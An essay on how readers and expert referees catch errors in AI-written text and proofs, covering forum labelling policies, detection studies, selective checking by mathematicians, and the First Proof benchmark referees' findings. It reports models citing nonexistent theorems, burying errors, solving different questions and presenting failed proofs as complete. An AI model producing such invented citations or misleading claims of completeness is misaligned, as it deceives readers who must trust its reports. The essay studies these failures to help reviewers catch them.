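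A reader can lose reliable reports of failure, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem for even numbers and mentions that she spent a year on the odd case and got nowhere with the standard method. That remark may be the most useful part of the paper for someone planning to work on the odd case, but a colleague can verify every line of the proof without learning anything about that year. A model trained on thousands of papers can easily produce a similar remark with no failed attempt behind it.

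One of TsviBT's critics pointed out that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, already wrote code and corrected its own mistakes while working on hard tasks, so a statement that a method failed might accurately report what the model did. But the reader can't tell from the statement alone whether it is accurate. She needs a record of the run or, better, the code, which she can run again. She also has to look up each reference before relying on it, because models sometimes cite papers that don't exist.

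### Two forums try to label the difference

LessWrong's moderators took much of their reasoning from TsviBT when they rewrote their LLM policy in March 2026. Their announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, explains that it was enough that the named author hadn't written the text, so they didn't need to decide whether models have minds. They compare unmarked model text to plagiarism, which takes credit from someone else and also misinforms readers about what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that she didn't write the sentence and isn't confident of it.

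Under the earlier guideline, people who wrote with a model had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice the last requirement amounted to a ban, which the moderators admit they enforced very inconsistently on established users. The new rule requires "LLM output" to go in a marked block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing by a model is exempt, and so is code. People may also use facts and arguments they found with a model's help, as long as the wording is their own. Software automatically rejects posts with too much unmarked model text.

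Many objections concerned writing that mixed human and AI work. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it in his style and then edits the result. He feared having to label several of his popular posts with something readers would take to mean "slop which you should ignore". He proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as if they had written every word. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, answered that he had been surprised by how bad people were at judging whether this was true of their own posts, including some people with high standing on the forum. But he was happy to exempt light editing of a dictated draft. Another writer, two-thirds of the way through a long series made like this, at first defended the method, but then reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by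 hand.

Other readers worried about the ban on borrowed language, since anyone who talks to a model regularly will pick up terms from it. Habryka said that the moderators meant whole phrases, not single terms. The blocks were hard to see because they differed from the surrounding text mainly in their font. One reader nearly complained that the announcement had broken its own rule, then noticed that Claude's contribution was in a block. Habryka defended the subtlety, saying that a more obtrusive label would discourage people from using it.

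One reader thought the rule marked the wrong thing, and would much rather have known which facts came from a model than which sentences did. This seems right for someone who wants to know whether a post is true. The rule requires a label on a carefully checked paragraph in the model's words, but not on a model's mistake that the author has reworded. It makes better sense as a way to protect testimony, since the unmarked text is supposed to be the author speaking for herself.

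The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose model writing at the top of their posts. Some people disclosed uses that didn't require it. Others posted barely edited model text under a note saying that they had substantially revised and endorsed it. On 3 July 2026 the moderators replaced the notes with automatic labels from Pangram, a commercial detector. A post now gets either no label or one of three, which range from partly to almost entirely AI-written. The moderators chose thresholds that they expect will miss some posts with a little model text. Authors can preview their label before publishing and dispute it afterwards.

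The EA Forum's moderators worried about readers' time because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. One user raised an objection also made on LessWrong, that a label covering only wording misses people who repeat a model's errors in their own words. Another replied that research quality was a separate matter that readers' votes could handle, and that he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person.

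Automatic labels also avoid a problem with voluntary ones. Nielsen (2026), in *Using LLMs at Oxide*, quotes Cantrill's view that people who volunteer that a model produced their work are implicitly distancing themselves from responsibility for it. A voluntary label can therefore serve as an excuse when readers wanted the author to vouch for the text.

### Can readers tell without a label?

Software has become very good at recognising model prose. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, collects audits of the detector Pangram. In one, by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and all 297 passages that models had written from basic prompts, but it missed 30 of 297 when the prompts specified a particular author's style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human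 or AI author*, found that general-purpose models can now do as well when simply asked. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

Desai and colleagues also asked who had come up with the ideas. When people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas 98 per cent of the time, but another version of Gemini 4 did so only 30 per cent of the time. Pangram doesn't assess who came up with the ideas, so readers can infer little about where an EA Forum post's claims came from if the post has no label.

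Most people are far worse than the software at telling human writing from machine writing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50 per cent. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news texts and showed no significant ability to distinguish the two.

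But the review probably understates how well the best readers do, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters in each study rather than the number of judgements they made. With two raters, even a perfect score has a range that extends down to 34 per cent. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised 97 and 99 per cent of AI-generated personal statements, yet by this measure they did not clearly beat chance.

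Practice seems to make people much better at recognising AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which training raised untrained people's accuracy only to about 55 per cent, and a study in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles without knowing how many were Claude's, and got 108 right. Half of the 12 mistakes were failures to spot Claude's writing, and half were false alarms. The reader caught all 30 introductions that Claude wrote with instructions to follow a standard structure, but only 24 of the 30 it wrote with a basic prompt.

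Being alert may help too. In one small study in Ramos's review, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had no warning. A referee who isn't thinking about the possibility is closer to the people who had no warning.

Readers are also badly placed to judge how well they recognise machine-written text. A LessWrong commenter compared this to the old argument about whether mp3 files sound worse than uncompressed recordings. Many listeners were certain they could hear the difference, and with poor-quality files they could. When they couldn't, they assumed the recording was uncompressed, so they never noticed their mistakes. Likewise, a reader who sees 100 machine-written posts and recognises the 30 clumsiest will remember being right 30 times. She will take the other 70 for human writing, and may conclude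 that models always write badly. To find out how good she is, she would have to judge a mix of human and machine writing without being told which is which, then check her answers.

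## How much of an argument do expert reviewers actually work through?

It would matter less who wrote a text if reviewers worked through every argument from beginning to end. One would most expect this in mathematics, where the argument is on the page, editors choose referees who know the subject, and part of a referee's job is to decide whether the proof is correct. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all editors of mathematics journals, and collected about 100 referees' reports. When he asked interviewees what they did in practice, many began by saying that they did not read line by line, although some compared checking a proof to repeating an experiment in another science.

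### Where referees look

Greiffenhagen's interviewees usually start with the outline of a proof and then look for the few places where the author must have done something new. One of them first thinks about the problem and works out where the difficulty has to be, and will then open a 70-page paper at page 37. Another had recently read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

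Reviewers also slow down when something looks wrong. A lemma might not fit with what they know from other papers, or a theorem might seem too strong for the methods used to prove it. One interviewee became suspicious when an author suddenly gave less detail, and from then on wanted someone to check every word.

Line Andersen had heard much the same from seven mathematicians she interviewed for a 2017 paper. In her summary, which D'Alessandro quotes in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, referees compare each intermediate result with what they already know, and ask whether it is reasonable and whether the kind of tools used could prove it. If the result passes, they usually don't read its proof line by line, and save that for the parts that surprise them or look suspicious. This is *selective checking*, in which a reader examines some steps closely and accepts the rest because they are plausible.

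Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours refereeing an average paper, compared with two to six in other disciplines, and some had spent 50 hours or more. Because refereeing takes so long, editors usually ask for only one report. If the person who believed the second part of the 34-page paper was its only referee, the journal had no independent check of that part.

Editors disagree about how much checking to expect. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Of the 11 who said how much a referee should check, six wanted all the proofs checked in detail and five wanted some of them checked. One of the six added that, realistically, he was happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors thought that 52 per cent of referees did a good job of checking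 correctness. That estimate comes from a handful of people, and nobody compared it with the referees' actual work.

The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, thought that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. In his account, someone reads the introduction and the statements of the results, "glances at the proofs" and recommends publication if everything seems okay. Nathanson often found mistakes in published papers and, whether or not he could fix them, concluded that the literature was unreliable.

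### What happens at a doubtful step

Even a referee who stops at a step may not reproduce the reasoning behind it. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes an earlier study in which Weber watched eight mathematicians decide whether short proofs were correct. On 77 occasions, one of them was unsure about a step. They proved the step themselves only 15 times. They sketched how a proof might go without filling in the details 33 times, and tried specific examples, sometimes just one, 19 times.

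In a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43 per cent said they quite often test a doubtful statement on one or more carefully chosen examples and, if it holds, read on. Twenty-eight per cent disagreed. Testing examples is a sensible way to catch mistakes, since many false statements fail in simple cases, but it can't establish that a step follows. For instance, the smallest positive whole number *n* that makes 1,141*n*² + 1 a perfect square has 26 digits, so a referee testing examples would not find it.

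Referees can also take account of who wrote the proof, because mathematics journals usually give them the author's name. In the same survey, 39 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof because they trusted its author, while 41 per cent disagreed. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they would look harder at an expert's work outside his usual area, and harder still at a first paper by someone with a new PhD. Editors defended considering the author as a way to ration referees' time, although they knew that good mathematicians sometimes make deep mistakes in very technical work.

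Experiments suggest that the author's name can affect a mathematician's judgement of an argument as well as how long she spends on it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes a study in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly by colleagues or by undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments varied with the supposed author. In a larger experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was, and half of them learned that it came from a book by the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood. Those who knew rated it 17 points higher out of 100. But that argument wasn't a proof, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used proofs, perhaps because the proofs were easy enough for people to judge for themselves.

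Trust can also make a reader work harder. One of Weber's eight mathematicians would assume that a friend's steps were correct and work hard to justify each one, but was less inclined to work through anything odd in a student's proof. A reviewer who tried to ignore where a proof came from would therefore give up information that many referees already use to decide where to look and how long to persist.

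### A short proof that divided 109 mathematicians

A referee who reads every line still has to decide what counts as a justified step. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument that the integral of 1/*x* is ln(*x*) plus a constant, a fact students learn early in calculus. They told the participants that the argument had been submitted to the *Mathematical Gazette*, a journal of expository mathematics.

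The argument depended on swapping a limit and an integral, which assumes that the area under a limiting curve is the limit of the areas. This isn't always true. For example, a rectangle of height *n* standing on the line between 0 and 1/*n* has area 1 however large *n* becomes. But any fixed point to the right of 0 eventually lies outside the rectangle, so the limiting curve has height zero there and no area beneath it. The swap is valid for the integral of 1/*x*, but the argument didn't include a justification.

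Twenty-nine of the mathematicians (27 per cent) judged the argument valid, and 80 judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 per cent of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then pointed out the unexplained swap, in case some participants had missed it. More than 80 per cent of participants agreed that this was a reasonable criticism, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the criticism wasn't enough to make it invalid. They may not have noticed the swap the first time, but most did not think it needed a justification.

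Two competent readers can therefore understand the same step equally well and disagree about whether it follows from what is on the page. This means that a referee's report that a proof is correct depends on what the referee was willing to accept as well as on the proof itself.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The participants disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual, and there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. This doesn't show how many of them would have caught a flawed proof. Across two smaller studies that Weber and colleagues describe, only 12 of 20 mathematicians rejected a short argument that its designers considered invalid because of a gap.

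### Proofs that are broken but fixable

Nathanson thought it made no difference whether he could fix the mistakes he found, but D'Alessandro argues that, in practice, whether mathematicians accept a proof depends mostly on whether they can fix its mistakes.

He calls a proof *broken* if it contains an error that makes the argument incorrect and that a typical expert couldn't immediately fix with a routine change. He calls it *fixable* if experts could correct its errors without developing significant new mathematics. A proof can be both. Grigori Perelman won credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional spaces, with papers that left many details to the reader. Several groups spent years working through them. One group reported incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but said they could all be corrected using Perelman's methods.

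D'Alessandro concludes that mathematicians accept some proofs that are not transferable, contrary to the idea that an acceptable proof must be. A transferable proof would convince an expert who properly considers the steps on the page. If a proof is broken, those steps should not convince her until she has found and repaired the error, and the page doesn't include the repair.

D'Alessandro thinks most mistakes are unlike the gaps that readers are used to filling. When an author leaves out a routine calculation, an expert can see what is missing and roughly how to supply it. To fix a mistake, she first has to spot something the author overlooked, then search for a repair that may not exist.

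He proposes instead that a proof should be *corrigible*, meaning that it is correct in outline and that experts could fix it where it is broken. Being fixable isn't enough. He imagines Alice, a calculus student who half-remembers a textbook proof in an exam and writes down a few confused lines. Any teacher could turn them into a correct proof, but nobody would accept what Alice wrote because, unlike Perelman, she had no workable plan.

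A referee who accepts a paper after selective checking is therefore often predicting that any errors in the parts she skimmed could be fixed. She hasn't reproduced the reasoning in those parts, so she bases this prediction on her knowledge of the subject, the parts she did read, and her experience that authors who understand why a theorem is true tend to make mistakes that leave the main idea intact. Alice's muddled prose would warn her that Alice was not such an author, but she would have less warning if someone had written up the same half-remembered proof fluently.

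The low standard for acceptance is easier to defend because a journal's decision isn't the last check. Hamami, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, argues that mathematicians are fallible but correct themselves, so with enough time and effort they will fix the proofs that can be fixed and reject the others. D'Alessandro adds that much stricter refereeing would slow down a process that already takes more than a year and a half at some leading journals, and that it would mostly catch errors that others would find later in any paper that mattered. Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that mistakes usually come to light when somebody tries to use a result, and that the author often finds them. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses may never be corrected. Later correction is also a poor safeguard for a reader who has to act on an argument now.

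### Errors planted on purpose

Nobody knows how many errors remain in published papers, so it is hard to say what share of them referees miss. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting known errors into papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, reported a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

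The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so the average never exceeded a third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, which means that chance alone hadn't decided which patients received which treatment. The *BMJ* ran several studies with planted errors, and no reviewer found every error.

Some of the reviewers received training before the second paper, either face to face or from a self-study package. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit had gone six months later. Training made little difference to how long they took. Trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained ones 109, according to *Impact of interventions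 to improve the quality of peer review*.

A reviewer who sees that a trial's randomisation was biased has good grounds to recommend rejection and may not bother to list eight more faults, so these results don't mean that reviewers would have let two-thirds of bad papers through. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of flawed arguments that a reviewer passes as sound, matters more to a reader and could be much lower than the share of errors the reviewer misses. The planted errors also concerned how to run a medical trial, so we can't apply the figures to proofs. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a flaw is absent because an expert reviewer didn't mention it.

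### When reading a quarter of a proof is enough

Selective checking works well if the referee can guess where the errors are. She often can when the author is human, because people tend to make mistakes where the work is hard. Someone who can prove a difficult lemma has usually done the routine calculations around it hundreds of times. He is more likely to make a mistake when he tries something new, and a referee who has struggled with the same problem will know which attempts usually fail.

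A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, exactly one of which is flawed. A referee reads 10 steps closely and skims the other 30. She catches the flaw 90 per cent of the time if it is in a step she reads closely, and always misses it otherwise.

Suppose a reviewer closely reads 10 of an argument's 40 steps and has a 90 per cent chance of catching a flaw in any step she reads. If she chooses well enough that her 10 steps include the flaw 80 per cent of the time, she catches it with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 40 steps, her 10 include it only a quarter of the time, and she catches it with probability 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. Her false acceptance rate rises from 28 per cent to 77.5 per cent, although she reads just as carefully and for just as long. To get back to 0.72, she would have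 to read 32 steps closely. If each step takes an hour, her reading time would rise from 10 hours, about what Greiffenhagen's interviewees spend on a paper, to 32.

A second referee wouldn't help much if she had the same training and chose the same 10 steps. Even if the two never missed a flaw in those steps, they would catch only a quarter of the flaws spread evenly through the argument. They would also agree most of the time, which could give an editor false confidence. Geist and colleagues found that referees for a mathematics conference agreed far more often than referees in neuroscience and information science. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the others averaged 0.13. This suggests that mathematicians share standards for what to accept, though they may also tend to skip the same steps.

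Nobody has measured the actual figure that the 80 per cent stands for, and there are reasons to think referees overestimate it. They learn where errors occur mainly from the errors they and their colleagues find, which are mostly in the places they check. If everyone skims a routine-looking step that contains a mistake, referees won't learn to read such steps more closely unless somebody later finds the mistake while using the result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees pointed out that a mistake has to be somewhere the author can't see it, which may well be in a step he thought too obvious to explain.

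Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had already sat through a course of lectures in which Wiles presented it, and had noticed nothing wrong. He found the flaw only when he went through the manuscript, frequently emailing Wiles about points he didn't understand. Wiles could easily answer most of the questions, but not the one that revealed the flaw.

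Referees check few papers that closely. For the rest, a referee relies on her sense of which steps need close checking. She developed that sense almost entirely from people's mistakes, and a language model may make mistakes in different places.

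## Which errors in language-model writing do trained readers miss?

Alice, the calculus student who half-remembered a proof, wrote it so badly that a reader could tell. Referees have long relied on similar signs. People usually needed years of practice to write a fluent proof, with the right terms in the right places and the lemmas in a sensible order, so weak mathematicians mostly wrote proofs that looked weak. This sign sometimes failed, but referees could spot it on the first page without extra work.

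Trained readers can miss errors that no human expert would make, because they have little reason to look for them. A language model can write like a good mathematician even without a valid proof. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes Tao on an earlier generation of models, whose flawed proofs often looked perfect. He said the errors were subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", and no human would have made them. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, had the same experience in early 2026. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes him describing a reader's typical reaction: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

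The same article describes two ways in which models hid their mistakes. They cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or they buried the crucial error deep in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that students make errors too, but they aren't trying to, whereas "the models are not very honest". (Whether training encourages this is a separate question.)

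### Ten unpublished problems, twice

Abouzaid helps organise First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so that no model can have seen the answers. In February 2026 the organisers released ten lemmas and gave anyone a week to prove them. Scientific American reported that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared correct, although experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's. Together the two companies had solved perhaps eight of the ten, at least partly, but Litt said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

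Nobody formally graded the first round, and Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI first thought one of its own attempts was likely to be correct, then reassessed it after experts and others criticised it, according to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. For some problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. Any flawed answer among those had therefore already got past a human reader.

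The organisers ran the second round themselves, as reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They gave four systems ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and allowed 24 hours with no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have models check one another's work. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard for two days in June to referee the answers. At least two referees reviewed each answer, and the answers carried random animal names so that the referees couldn't tell which system had written them.

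The referees graded the answers much as they would papers for a journal. "Minor revisions" covered correct proofs with poor writing or citations, and proofs with mistakes that the referee was confident someone in the field could fix without her having to check the correction. "Major revisions" meant a repair would take significant work, and rejection meant there was no clear way to save the strategy. The editors then settled on one verdict for each answer.

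| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical fault left it without an answer to one problem. The Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its runs. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed and 22 failed. Only about five of the failed answers included a statement that they were incomplete.

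The organisers had tried the ten problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of them. The set leaned towards problems that models find hard, so 22 in 39 is not the rate at which models got mathematics wrong in June.

The referees found these errors, so their reports are good evidence of what models get wrong and how much work it takes to notice. The reports can't show which errors the referees missed, because nobody planted known errors, as the *BMJ* researchers did. The referees also worked in unusually favourable conditions. Each read at most four answers, all to one problem in her own field, and knew that a machine had written them. A journal's referee often works alone and may not know that a machine wrote the text.

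### A reference in place of the hard step

The referees repeatedly complained that the answers gave meticulous detail in routine passages and then glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by saying that a claim followed from "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain it. ChatGPT's answer to a problem about matroids, which generalise independence among vectors, was mostly clear and covered easy material at length. At the crucial step, it offered one vague paragraph and several references to important books and papers that had nothing to do with the claim.

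These flaws were where a specialist would look first, which is partly encouraging for selective checking. But she may find only a reference there, with no argument to check. Human authors often finish a hard step by citing someone who has already done it, so the reference looks normal.

Reproducing an argument's reasoning doesn't check its citations, which a reader must either look up or take on trust. The geometer Larry Guth contributed a problem about how much a map between two four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. ChatGPT's answer deduced the result from a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem, and attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed, but a reader who didn't open the paper would have seen the right author, the right subject and a numbered proposition. Because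 the deduction was valid, she could have reproduced every inference on the page without finding a mistake.

ChatGPT and the UCLA harness made similar citation errors on a problem about weighted coin flips. Each coin has a weight and lands heads with probability *p*, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads is *p* on average, and the problem is to find the values of *p* for which this total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. Both systems relied on one lemma that compared weighted flips with ordinary ones and another that estimated the ordinary case. Each cited published work for both lemmas, but the referees couldn't find either lemma in ChatGPT's sources or, it seems, in the harness's.

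The referees constructed a counterexample to the harness's first lemma. They pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's lemma would settle a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. A reader who saw that the two answers agreed might have trusted them more, but both came from the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

A claim that is probably true can also have a false citation. ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid problem presented a key assertion as a fact from the literature, but one of its references proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the assertion was probably right and spent a lot of time trying to prove it, but concluded that a proof would take substantial work. Asking whether a statement is plausible, as referees often do with intermediate results, wouldn't have exposed this gap.

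Across the round, the referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 12 of the 39 answers. Many others left out work they should have credited. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about paper Möbius bands, and several answers to it followed an earlier paper of his, in places line by line. They even used his labels for the parts of the figure. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the lack of citations "egregious" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Omitting a source doesn't make a proof wrong, but it deprives the reader of an argument she could have compared with the proof.

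The instructions to ChatGPT may have contributed to the invented theorems. They required a complete proof or careful citation for every intermediate statement, and barred the model from returning until it had a complete proof. A model that can't prove a step can appear to comply by writing something that looks like a citation. But the prompt's writers were presumably trying to prevent gaps, and the other systems got references wrong even though they were told to check them.

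### A slip on page one, and a slip in a long calculation

The Princeton harness's answer to Guth's problem went wrong within a page by stating two false inequalities. A referee showed they were false by considering larger boxes. Doubling all the boxes' dimensions multiplies the left side of each inequality by 16 and the right side by 32, so some change of scale will break the inequality whichever side is supposed to be larger. The inequalities in Guth's original problem pass this test because both sides grow at the same rate.

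Checking units takes less than a minute, and physics students learn to do it. A referee might still skip it because preliminary estimates look routine and the difficult part comes later.

Mistakes are harder to find in long calculations. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and it withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

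Sign errors are common, but this one was unusual because two more papers had already built on it without exposing it. Use by the same model, or by people working from the same draft, is less likely to expose an error than use by someone unconnected to the work.

An experiment in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a model makes mistakes on familiar material. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, using only Euclid's axioms, definitions and earlier propositions. Another model checked for logical defects, and a separate audit checked for impossible figures, such as those with points in inconsistent positions. Two human experts reviewed everything flagged as wrong and confirmed errors in 26 of the 1,395 proofs, about 1.9 per cent.

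The model failed on four propositions in two of the three runs each. If the errors had fallen at random, the expected number of such propositions would have been about 0.5. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe these errors as incidental, because the model failed on no proposition in all three runs. The errors also fell mostly on hard propositions. Where the model failed, Euclid's proof averaged 755 words in the standard English translation, compared with 314 for the *Elements* as a whole. A reader could therefore have guessed roughly which proofs were likely to contain errors, but not which lines. The true error rate may be a little higher, because the experts checked only a sample of the proofs that had passed the first check.

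The correct proofs also took more work to read. Claude's averaged 568 words. About 40 per cent of the references in the models' proofs were to axioms and definitions, compared with 13 per cent in the human ones, a pattern Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". A referee with fixed time can read a smaller share of such a proof closely, and most of the steps she skips will look too elementary to be wrong.

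### When the proof answers a different question

A proof can be valid at every step and still prove something other than what was asked. The UCLA harness answered Guth's problem with a weaker theorem that followed from standard facts. Its answer to a problem about von Neumann algebras also failed to address the question. Someone who reads the problem once and then concentrates on whether each step follows may not go back to check whether the conclusion answers the problem.

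The error in Princeton's answer to the same problem would have been even harder for an outsider to catch. The task was to prove that certain algebras are "properly proximal". The answer used an invented definition of the term and cited in support a paper published before anyone had defined the concept for algebras of this general kind. Someone who knew the field would see at once that the definition was wrong, but an outsider would probably learn it from the answer and then check the steps against it.

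Readers can also change the question by accident. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results, and an early review of one reported that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. The result concerned games in which players who share quantum entanglement try to win many rounds at once. One step of the proof requires that, after the players have won certain rounds, their average probability of failure in the remaining rounds is above some threshold. The proof marks failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw a formula about success.

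The two versions of the formula are very different. If the threshold is 10 per cent and the players win the remaining rounds 95 per cent of the time, the average chance of success is far above the threshold, but the average chance of failure is below it. The objection was sound for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the audit withdrew the objection after someone checked the typeset page, and that accounts still listing it as an error in OpenAI's proof are out of date. The reviewer had reasoned correctly about the wrong text and so rejected a good step. Anyone who pastes a paper into another program before reading it runs the same risk, especially where a sign or a bar changes the meaning.

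### True almost everywhere

Some of the errors that are hardest to spot involve a real theorem that doesn't quite apply. One problem in the June round was about a randomly jiggling string that gets an extra push when it crosses zero. The systems had to prove or disprove that the string has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution over its possible shapes that doesn't change over time.

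A supposedly complete proof from ChatGPT needed a certain property to hold from every starting shape, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only from *almost* every shape, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. This gap leaves the proof incomplete, though it may seem like a technicality because events of probability zero don't normally matter.

A simpler system shows why omitting "almost" from "almost every starting point" matters. A counter sits on the line from 0 to 1. From any point except 0, it jumps to a point chosen uniformly at random, and from 0 it never moves. The uniform distribution is invariant, and the counter reaches it in one jump from every starting point except 0. But a counter that starts at 0 stays there, so the distribution concentrated at 0 is also invariant. If the counter reached the uniform distribution from every starting point,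 that would be the only invariant distribution.

Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The answer called the property the "key point", so a reader who checked that property would have been looking in the right place. She would have found a real theorem about the right subject, and someone who half-remembered that theorem might well have read "every" into it.

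Princeton's answer to the Möbius band problem made a cruder error by applying a theorem that didn't cover the problem. Schwartz had already proved that a paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, provided that bending it doesn't change any lengths. But his problem for First Proof allowed maps that shrink some edges and stretch others. Recognising a theorem is one of the main ways an expert saves time, but to catch this error the expert would also have to remember what the theorem assumes.

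### Words and warnings that do no work

Readers try to make sense of what they read, which can make an empty phrase seem meaningful. One of Princeton's answers referred to evaluating a "ring at a vector space". A ring is a collection of things that can be added and multiplied, so there is nothing in it to evaluate. The same answer used "exactly", "strictly" and "mathematically identical" where they didn't belong. These words suggest care, and a reader can easily pass over them without asking what is exactly equal to what.

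The referees also accepted some good proofs because they were willing to guess at meanings. The UCLA harness answered a topology problem with a counterexample that relied heavily on the word "admissible" but never defined it. The referees took the word to mean a condition from the original problem, and on that reading the argument was correct. Vagueness is therefore hard to use as a warning sign. A reader has to try the charitable interpretation, then check that the proof works with the same meaning every time the word appears.

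A proof's overview can also mislead readers. ProofCouncil correctly solved a problem in computability theory, but one referee called its description of its strategy "at best misleading". The proof didn't depend on that description, but a referee who relies on a misleading outline to decide what to check may start in the wrong place.

Caveats are even harder to interpret, because readers tend to take them as a sign of honesty. Princeton's answer to a combinatorics problem opened with a statement that the solution was only partial, but much of the answer was written as if the solution were complete. The Momus team later explained that the software around the model had inserted some of the disclaimers in its outputs after runs went wrong, so those disclaimers weren't there because anyone had found a weak step.

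By contrast, ProofCouncil made clear in its attempt at Guth's problem that it hadn't proved the main result. It reduced the result to an inequality that it didn't justify, so the referees knew exactly what was missing. A useful caveat identifies a particular step and weakens the conclusion. If a reader could delete the caveat without having to change anything else, she learns very little from it.

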